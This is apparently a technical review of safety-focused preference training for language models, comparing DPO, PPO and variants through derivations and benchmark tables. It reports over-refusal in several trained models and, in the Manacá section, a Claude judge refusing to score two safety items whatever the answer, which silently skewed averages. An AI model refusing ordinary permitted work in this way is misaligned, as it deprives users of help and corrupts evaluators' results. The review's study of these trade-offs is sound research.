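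A less encouraging explanation, which Plaut doubts but could not rule out, is that the helpfulness training was weak. The original models already scored between 2.17 and 2.69 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had little room to improve, while their safety scores were between 1.39 and 1.74. A second stage that changes a model little will leave earlier safety gains in place, regardless of how the order of training affects safety.

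Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores only moved the models to another point on that line. Better behaviour was possible, since GPT-5.1, whose attempts were in the training data, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. Training on the average had far fewer usable pairs, which may be why the models did not learn GPT-5.1's strategies. The study covers only one benchmark and one training method. Limited computing power restricted its scope, including the choice of models, and Plaut considers it unclear how far the results generalise.

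## How DPO safety training fails

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall smoothly while the desired refusal becomes less likely. In the earlier example, with beta at 0.1, the refusal had a log-probability of −10 under the reference model and the harmful answer had −8. Suppose training lowers these to −12 and −20. The changes are −2 and −12, so the margin is 10 and the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.313. This is less than half the starting loss of 0.693, and lower than the 0.474 in the case where the refusal became more likely, even though the refusal is now about seven times less likely than before training.

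The lost probability goes to other answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. These could be better refusals or different harmful answers. The loss would be 0.313 either way because it has no term for answers outside the pair, so a developer needs another measurement to tell which happened.

### Pairs that are too similar

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

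To see how simple a setup could produce this failure, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model with SFT on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the preferred word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

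| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other forms of "Sure" |

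When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, much of it moved to words that meant the opposite. The same happened with IPO and with models that had not been through SFT.

The failure comes from how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, and the scores determine the probabilities. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred meaning.

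In a toy model, one number represents how strongly each word expresses disagreement, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". The text's number starts at 2, and multiplying it by each word's number gives scores of −2, 2 and 3, or probabilities of 0.5%, 27% and 73%. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers the text's number, because 1 − 1.5 is negative. By the time it reaches −1, "No" has gone from 0.4 to 1.6 times as likely as "Never", and the loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has dropped from 27% to 11%, while that of "Yes" has risen to 82%.

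For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for each pair, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \|s_w\|^2$$

Here s_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the preferred answer, and s_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. Two identical answers score 0, and two answers with unrelated vectors score well below 0. The score was tested by running DPO on separate groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

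### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then built preference pairs meant only to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and had each model write two answers to each harmful prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over compliant answers. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

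After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Since the training data contained nothing about helpfulness, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, and some of the probability moved to compliant answers. Training only on these pairs lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

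Their remedy is to train only on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because long rejected answers tend to raise the score. Keeping the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals declined again. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented the decline but raised refusals by less. DPO on answers from a varied set of models, labelled by people, caused no displacement, so DPO can work when the two answers are different enough.

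Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, although many of the discarded pairs were not useful for training. Simpler rules would miss them. SafeDPO, for example, drops pairs with two harmful answers but keeps those with two safe ones. The problem grows for methods that sample new pairs from the model, because a safer model more often produces two refusals. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and one set of harmful prompts, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Still, a drop of 41 percentage points in a run that aimed only at refusal is large enough to take seriously.

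### Answers that no pair contains

Xu and colleagues studied the same weakness theoretically. They proved that every policy PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO could not reach this way.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, in which every policy defines a set of reward scores. The DPO loss therefore can't go lower than the loss of the best reward model. The PPO solution is the policy that optimises this reward model perfectly. Beta times its log-ratios equals the reward model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels in every comparison. The PPO solution therefore has the same loss as the best reward model, so it minimises the DPO loss.

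Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and one preference pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A DPO solution | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| The PPO solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives answer 1 a probability of a and answer 2 a probability of b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, however small a is. A policy that gives answer 3 nine times out of ten and answer 1 otherwise therefore has zero loss, even if answer 3 is harmful. PPO can't produce this policy, because answer 3 has zero probability under the reference model and PPO keeps it at zero.

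The example depends on that exact zero, which a language model never produces. If the reference model instead gives answer 3 a probability of 0.01% and beta is 0.1, the DPO solution in the table is also the PPO solution for a reward model that scores answer 3 about 1.07 points above answer 1. The preference data is consistent with such a reward model, because no pair includes answer 3. With a realistic reference model, the two methods therefore have essentially the same set of perfect solutions, as the result of Rafailov and colleagues also implies. The first half of the theorem still holds, but the second half is a weak basis for claiming that PPO is safer. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation, which neither method achieves in practice.

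PPO and DPO still differ in how training chooses among the solutions. PPO samples answers from the policy, so if the model starts to give answer 3, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model. Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so answer 3 can become common without affecting the loss. Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with eight prompts, eight possible answers and preference pairs that covered only some of them. DPO raised the probability of an answer that appeared in none of the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The fitted reward model also overrated some of the missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them, and PPO learned the best answers. This small task shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in language models.

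### A push that fades

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a gradient analysis to explain how training can stall before the refusal becomes likely. The weight σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin m grows. Suppose training has lowered the harmful answer's log-probability by 50 and left the refusal's unchanged at −10. The margin is then 50, so with beta at 0.1 the pair has almost stopped affecting the model, but the refusal is no more likely than before. This may not matter when the aim is to rank two decent answers, but in safety training the refusal needs a high absolute probability.

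The analysis also shows why DPO does not constrain answers outside the pair. An answer's log-probability is its raw score minus a normalising term that depends on the scores of all possible answers. SFT raises the log-probability of a single answer, so it also lowers the scores of all the others through the normalising term. DPO subtracts one log-probability from another, which cancels the normalising term, so the update raises one score and lowers another without directly affecting the rest. If the changes to the network's shared weights also raise the score of an unseen harmful answer, the loss does not lower it again. Zhao, Cai and colleagues treat each answer as a single token to get this result, and they establish only that such a rise is possible.

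Their proposed repair, *dual-objective optimisation for refusal* (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y_s \mid x, y_h^{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is SFT on the safe answer y_s. The input is the prompt followed by the opening tokens of a harmful answer y_h, and the model learns to refuse from that point. The gradient towards the refusal keeps its full weight throughout training. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model, and its gradient fades as that answer becomes less likely. W-DOOR, a further version, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, which it identifies by comparing the reference model with one that has already had safety training.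 Both versions also include SFT on harmless examples to preserve general ability.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures give success rates for attacks that begin the model's answer with harmful text, attacks found by automated search, and attacks spread over several conversation turns. The last column gives the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Harmful opening | Automated search | Several turns | Over-refusal |
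|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT on refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DPO made the model safer against the first two kinds of attack, so its failure here is milder than the one Razin and colleagues found, perhaps because each training pair set a safe answer against a harmful one. Even so, DPO was three times as vulnerable to harmful openings as SFT. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of the refusals in the training data lower probabilities than the original model did. DOOR's advantage over DPO against harmful openings comes mostly from its SFT term, since SFT alone reached 7.1%. No method helped much against attacks over several turns,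 which the training data did not include, and W-DOOR's gains came with more over-refusal.

### Most of the learning happens in the first few tokens

Attacks that start the model's answer with harmful text work because safety training tends to change only the start of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for both SFT and DPO. Once a refusal is under way, even a model without safety training can usually predict how it continues, so training on those later tokens changes the model little.

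In SFT, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If a token near the end has a probability of 95%, the push is only 0.05. The same pattern holds for harmful answers, because the model can also continue them confidently once they have begun. DPO's gradient is a weighted difference between the summed token gradients of the refusal and the harmful answer, so early tokens dominate it too.

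The formal version assumes that after some position in the answer, the model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of each later prediction is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the network's weights can affect its scores. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the training steps are small enough, the predictions at later positions stay close to the original model's throughout training. The trained model would then begin with a refusal when it writes the whole answer itself, but if given the start of a harmful answer, it would continue much as the original model would.

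The assumption holds only loosely in practice. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.14 × C, which is a real restriction. With ε at 0.5, it is C, which holds for any probability, so the theorem guarantees nothing more at the measured values. The general tendency is still plausible, since the push on a later token, at 0.5, is about half the push on an unlikely first token.

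Zhao, Cai and colleagues also found direct evidence by measuring how far each method moved the model's predictions at each position in the answer. DPO's changes fell mainly on the first few tokens, while SFT on refusals after harmful openings spread them more evenly. The explanation fits this too, because a switch to refusing is very unlikely in the middle of a harmful answer, so p is small and the push is strong again. Lyu and colleagues did not analyse PPO, so their result doesn't show that PPO avoids the problem.

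### Balanced DPO

Some researchers have tried to repair DPO by keeping the preference pairs but changing how much each answer counts in training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how well a model understands each answer from the mutual information between the prompt and the answer. Mutual information here is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it writes without a prompt, minus its uncertainty with the prompt. A high value means the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict, which is narrower than understanding it.

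They computed this for 20,000 pairs from SafeRLHF and split the pairs in half by whether the two answers had similar or very different values. DPO on the pairs with very different values produced larger margins during training but a less safe model. With Mistral-7B, the model trained on the pairs with similar values was safer by 1.3 percentage points on StrongREJECT and by 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest. These gaps are small, but this is another case where the run with the better training curve produced the worse model.

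Balanced DPO multiplies each answer's log-ratio by its own weight:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

I_w and I_l are the mutual information of the preferred and rejected answers, and α, set to 1.5, controls the strength of the adjustment. If I_w is 2 and I_l is 1, the preferred answer gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. Training therefore pushes less on the answer the model understands better. An additional scaling factor keeps each pair's total weight the same as in ordinary DPO.

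The figures below are the percentages of safe answers, first to plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and then under an attack found by automated search.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Plain requests | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Automated attack | 97.4% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Plain requests | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
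| Mistral-7B | Automated attack | 77.0% | 65.3% | 46.7% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Plain requests | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Automated attack | 75.4% | 90.5% | 79.2% | 90.9% |

On Mistral, DPO and SafeDPO made the model safer on plain requests but less safe under attack. A developer who tested only with plain requests would have missed the decline. Of the three methods, only Balanced DPO improved every row. On Qwen, it took 1.9 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for DPO.

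The explanation for the improvement is less convincing than the results. On harmful prompts, the preferred answers tended to have the higher mutual information, so Balanced DPO usually weakens the push towards the refusal and strengthens the push away from the harmful answer. But according to the gradient analysis by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, the push towards the refusal was already too weak. The two accounts conflict, and no experiment has compared the methods directly. An ablation on Qwen also suggests that the weights explain only part of the improvement. On StrongREJECT, the weights alone added 1.3 points to DPO's score, the scaling factor alone added 2.6, and the two together added 8. The study used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so it did not measure over-refusal.

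### Suan

Over-refusal was the main target of Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They skipped the derivation from the shared objective and designed the gradient they wanted, then worked back to a loss that produces it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w|x) - \log \pi(y_l|x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

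The first part compares the current probabilities of the two answers, whereas DPO compares how far each has moved from the reference model. At the start of the opening example, with τ at 1, the weight on the pair is σ(1) = 0.73, because the harmful answer is still the more likely one. After training, the refusal leads by 8, and the weight is about 0.0001. DPO's weight is still 0.27 then, so it keeps widening the gap even though the model already strongly favours the refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute much of DPO's over-refusal to this continued training on pairs the model already gets right.

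The second part works against likelihood displacement. It pulls the log-probability of each answer back towards its value under the reference model, with a force of at most 0.5 times beta. In the example, it would pull the refusal back up with a force of 0.38 times beta, but it would also pull the harmful answer back up with a force of nearly 0.5 times beta, which is undesirable in safety training.

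The comparison covers eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, trained first with SFT and then with each method on SafeRLHF pairs. On Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers much less probable, and Suan largely prevented this. The table shows scores averaged over the eight models. HarmBench measures attack success, XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal, and the last column is a judge's rating of helpfulness from 1 to 5.

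| Training | HarmBench | XSTest | OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Suan refused far fewer harmless requests than DPO and gave more helpful answers, but its attack success rate was more than twice as high. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. Part of the safety gap may come from answer length. The first part of the loss compares the probabilities of whole answers, and a long text usually has a much lower probability than a short one. A detailed harmful answer can therefore be less likely than a brief refusal before training begins, in which case the pair has almost no effect on training.

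The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using three of the benchmarks on which they later tested it, and left the other methods at their published defaults. They measured safety with direct harmful requests and did not test prompts written to get round the training.

The DPO row shows that likelihood displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. On Gemma-2 the preferred answers became less likely, yet DPO cut the model's HarmBench attack success rate from 42.0% to 6.7%. The lost probability presumably went mostly to other refusals. For a model that has just learned to refuse, displacement may therefore cause over-refusal more often than compliance. By contrast, in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models already refused and most pairs contained two refusals.

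### Perfect training accuracy with no refusals

DPO can also leave a model unchanged while the training metrics look ideal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, and another used about 28,000 pairs that other researchers had published.

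The remaining attempt, on the first generation of the model, followed standard advice. Each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer that the model itself had written, with beta at 0.1. After 153 steps, training accuracy was about 1.0, so the margin favoured the refusal in nearly every pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts, and its answers did not change even on the training prompts.

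The refusals became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. The average reward for a refusal rose to +0.85. Reward is usually defined as beta times the log-ratio, so with a beta of 0.1 the log-ratio was 8.5, and the refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely. But if a refusal starts with a probability of one in a billion, a 5,000-fold increase raises it only to about one in 200,000, and the model will practically never write it. Accuracy is even less informative, because any positive margin counts as a success.

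Menezes and colleagues explain that the training metrics compare two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates when writing freely. They advise developers never to take a high margin or accuracy as a sign of success without checking the model's own answers. With only 16 test prompts, zero refusals is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%, so the result shows that DPO did far too little but not that it had no effect.

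Menezes and colleagues solved the problem with SFT in the second generation of the model, training directly on 1,539 refusals mixed with 280 examples of helpful answers and 1,700 general ones. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, up from about 1–3%, but also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The SFT and DPO runs used different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the formula for the shared optimum, under which refusals need a reasonable probability before DPO begins.

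A model used to judge generated answers can itself refuse to score them. When Menezes and colleagues used Claude as the judge on a separate benchmark, it refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was. The average therefore covered only the other four, with no indication that two were missing. Eight of the project's earlier evaluation reports had the same gap, and Menezes and colleagues now recommend reporting how often the judge refuses.

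## Data needs, computing cost and safety results compared

DPO needs less computing than PPO because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers. Published comparisons differ on whether PPO's extra computing produces a safer model. The result depends heavily on the starting model, the preference pairs and how well the researchers tuned each method.

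### Data, memory and time

Both methods can start from the same preference pairs, such as those in HH-RLHF (about 170,000 comparisons) or SafeRLHF (more than 30,000). DPO needs no other data. PPO also needs prompts, and it uses the pairs to train a reward model unless the developer already has a judge that can score answers. Prompts are cheaper than pairs because nobody has to label them.

The amount of data can matter less than what it covers. Niu and colleagues trained their GRPO-based method on 11,000 SafeRLHF examples, 40% of the training set, and got almost the same results as with the full set. Xu and colleagues tested coverage by training on a subset of HH-RLHF that contains only helpfulness comparisons. Training on the full dataset raised the SFT model's dialogue score from 0.532 to 0.718 with PPO and 0.615 with DPO. Training on the subset raised it to only 0.602 and 0.544, which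 is 38% of the full-data improvement for PPO and 14% for DPO.

DPO also keeps fewer networks in memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training it takes about 56 GB, because the optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter. If all the networks in a run are this size, the approximate totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
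|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 70 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 84 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| Safe RLHF | Policy, two critics | Reference model, reward model, cost model | 210 GB |

These figures leave out the memory needed to process the text. A developer can reduce them by using a smaller reward model or moving frozen networks off the GPU. With DPO, the developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, because neither the reference model nor the preference pairs change.

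PPO also needs computation to sample answers. Xu and colleagues' PPO runs on dialogue went through the prompts five times, with answers of up to 256 tokens. With 30,000 prompts, the policy would generate 150,000 answers, or up to 38 million tokens, one token at a time. The reward model, critic and reference model would then process them all. The paper's DPO runs went through the pairs twice. With 30,000 pairs, the policy would process 120,000 stored answers, each in a single pass, without generating any.

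Niu and colleagues found that one GRPO training step took 108 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 129 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the KL penalty, the steps took 81 and 94 seconds. The penalty adds about a third to the training time because the reference model has to process every sampled answer. Peak GPU memory was about 70 GB in all four cases. In the balanced DPO experiments, a complete DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 1.5 hours, about as long as 40 to 50 of these GRPO steps. This comparison is rough because the hardware and batch sizes may differ.

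### PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiment is the best-documented comparison of the two methods on safety, although its models are now several generations old. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They then trained it with PPO or DPO on SafeRLHF pairs, merging the helpfulness and safety labels so that safety took priority.

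The Safe RLHF project's own reward and cost models scored the answers. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model that project released, and a lower harm score is better. Each indented DPO row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
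| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| – after extra SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| – without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| – without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
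| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

Plain DPO made the model only slightly safer but less helpful. Xu and colleagues suspected the cause was a mismatch between the answers the model had learned in Alpaca SFT and those in the SafeRLHF pairs. They gave the model extra SFT on the safe answers in SafeRLHF, used the result as the reference model, and ran DPO again. The safety rate rose by 16.4 points and helpfulness by 2.57.

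Much of that gain probably came from the extra SFT. Xu and colleagues' main results include an SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which is probably the one with the extra SFT. If so, the extra SFT raised the safety rate by 10.5 points before DPO, and DPO then added 19.7 points, compared with 13.8 without the extra SFT. The extra SFT made PPO only slightly safer but raised its helpfulness score from 1.69 to 4.47.

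In pairs with two unsafe answers, DPO was also training the model to favour one harmful answer over another. Removing those pairs raised the safety rate by 9 points and the helpfulness score to 2.46, above plain PPO's 1.69. This was the only version of DPO that scored above plain PPO on helpfulness, but nearly one in five of its answers was still unsafe, and PPO after the same SFT was both safer and more helpful.

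The same filter made PPO less safe. Its helpfulness score rose to 5.88, but its safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6%, so the share of unsafe answers grew about fifteenfold. This is probably because a reward model can learn degrees of harm from a pair of harmful answers without PPO training the policy directly on either, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the preferred answer in each pair. The two methods may therefore need different filtering for the same dataset.

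Removing the pairs with two safe answers as well left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The safety rate rose to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell by 5.32. PPO's helpfulness score also fell when its reward model was trained only on such pairs.

Iterative DPO replaced all of the dataset's answers. The model with the extra SFT wrote new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. Each later round sampled from the latest model and used it as the reference. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate after two rounds, but its helpfulness stayed around −3. This is puzzling because nearly all the sampled answers were safe by round 3, so most pairs should have compared two safe answers, which could have made the model more helpful. The reward model may have given cautious answers higher scores, although PPO also used a learned reward model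 and ended up far more helpful. Iterative DPO also loses much of DPO's computing advantage, since it needs a reward model and new answers in every round.

The results were similar with the original Llama 7B. Filtered DPO reached a safety rate of 93.1%, iterative DPO 100% and PPO 98.6%, and PPO was again the only one of the three with a positive helpfulness score. Xu and colleagues' summary table labels the filtered version "DPO", so its 95.8% safety rate on Llama 2 could be mistaken for that of unmodified DPO, which reached only 55.4%.

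The scoring may favour PPO and iterative DPO. The models that scored the final answers were not used in training, but they probably learned from mostly the same SafeRLHF labels as the training reward model. If so, they could share its mistakes and give high scores to a policy that exploited them. The experiment also did not measure over-refusal, so the low helpfulness scores are the only hint that the safest DPO models refused too often.

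### Whose answers the pairs contain

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that DPO works better when the answers in the pairs resemble what the model would write itself. The effect was clearest in programming. Models trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when the starting point was a 13-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and 12.8% when it was a version that had been through SFT on similar programs. Models trained with PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points, so the mismatch mattered far less for PPO, which samples its own answers.

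Li and colleagues, who built the small Index model at the Chinese video company Bilibili, compared two sources of refusals for safety training. In the first scheme, the preferred answer was a refusal from a human-written collection, and the rejected answer came from their own SFT model. In the second, the preferred answer was a refusal that the SFT model generated when given a system prompt to refuse. The human-written refusals made the model refuse more often and forget abilities it already had. The self-generated refusals avoided both problems, so Li and colleagues adopted them. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

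Their explanation is that the human-written refusals had high *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of 50% on average, and a perplexity of 10 means 10%. A 30-token refusal would have a log-probability of about −21 in the first case and −69 in the second. Making the second refusal likely requires a much larger change to the model, which is more likely to affect its responses to other prompts.

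The wording of a refusal may matter too. In Li and colleagues' example, the human-written refusal apologises and invites another question without mentioning the request, so it would fit any prompt. The self-generated one declines to help make computer viruses. A model trained on the generic refusal could more easily learn to give it in response to every prompt.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took both answers in each preference pair from the model being trained. They first used SFT on refusals and helpful answers in many languages. The model then wrote three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus one refusal it was instructed to write, and a larger model labelled them all. A harmful prompt produced a pair only if the model had given both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, they preferred a helpful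 answer to a refusal, using the instructed refusal if the model had not refused on its own.

For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, this gave 58,272 pairs, only 5,088 of them from harmful prompts. The SFT data contained about 208,000 examples with harmful prompts, but after SFT the model complied so rarely that most of them yielded no pair. The DPO stage therefore mostly trained the model against over-refusal. Each entry below gives results for the original instruction-tuned model, then after SFT, then after DPO. Attack success and over-refusal on matched prompts are averages across many languages, while OR-Bench is a separate set of harmless English prompts.

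| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal on matched prompts | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |

SFT produced most of the reduction in attack success, and DPO then reversed much of the over-refusal that SFT had caused on the matched prompts, which are harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Many of the prompts in the DPO pairs are of the same kind. On OR-Bench, DPO made Apertus and Olmo refuse more often, so the improvement may be partly specific to the style of the training prompts.

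Both benchmarks have noisy labels. Human raters agreed that the matched prompts were harmless only 65% of the time, and a judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. SFT lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.0% to 67.9%, and DPO did not restore it. Neuwinger and colleagues did not run the same DPO stage on pairs from another model, so the results show that self-sampled pairs can work but not that they work better.

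Pairs from other models do not always cause problems. Plaut made agents safer by training them on attempts by 27 models. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with self-sampled pairs, most of which contained two refusals, but not with answers from a varied set of models. DPO seems to need answers that are familiar to the model but different from each other. Neuwinger and colleagues' rule for harmful prompts meets both conditions, since each pair contains a refusal and an unsafe answer from the same model. However, as the model gets safer, it produces fewer unsafe answers to learn from, unless someone finds prompts on which it still fails.

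### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, gave several methods the same starting model and data. The model was a version of LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, that had been through SFT on general instructions only. Training used about 9,700 general examples from AlpacaFarm and 10,800 safety pairs from SafeRLHF, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one.

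Besides PPO and DPO, the comparison included two relatives of DPO. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation (ORPO) adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, and it needs no reference model. The comparison also included best-of-16 sampling, in which the unchanged SFT model writes 16 answers and PPO's reward model is used to select the highest-scoring one.

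A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether each answer to a harmful prompt was harmful. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful, for prompts from the training dataset's test split and from two datasets not used in training.

| Training | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
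| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

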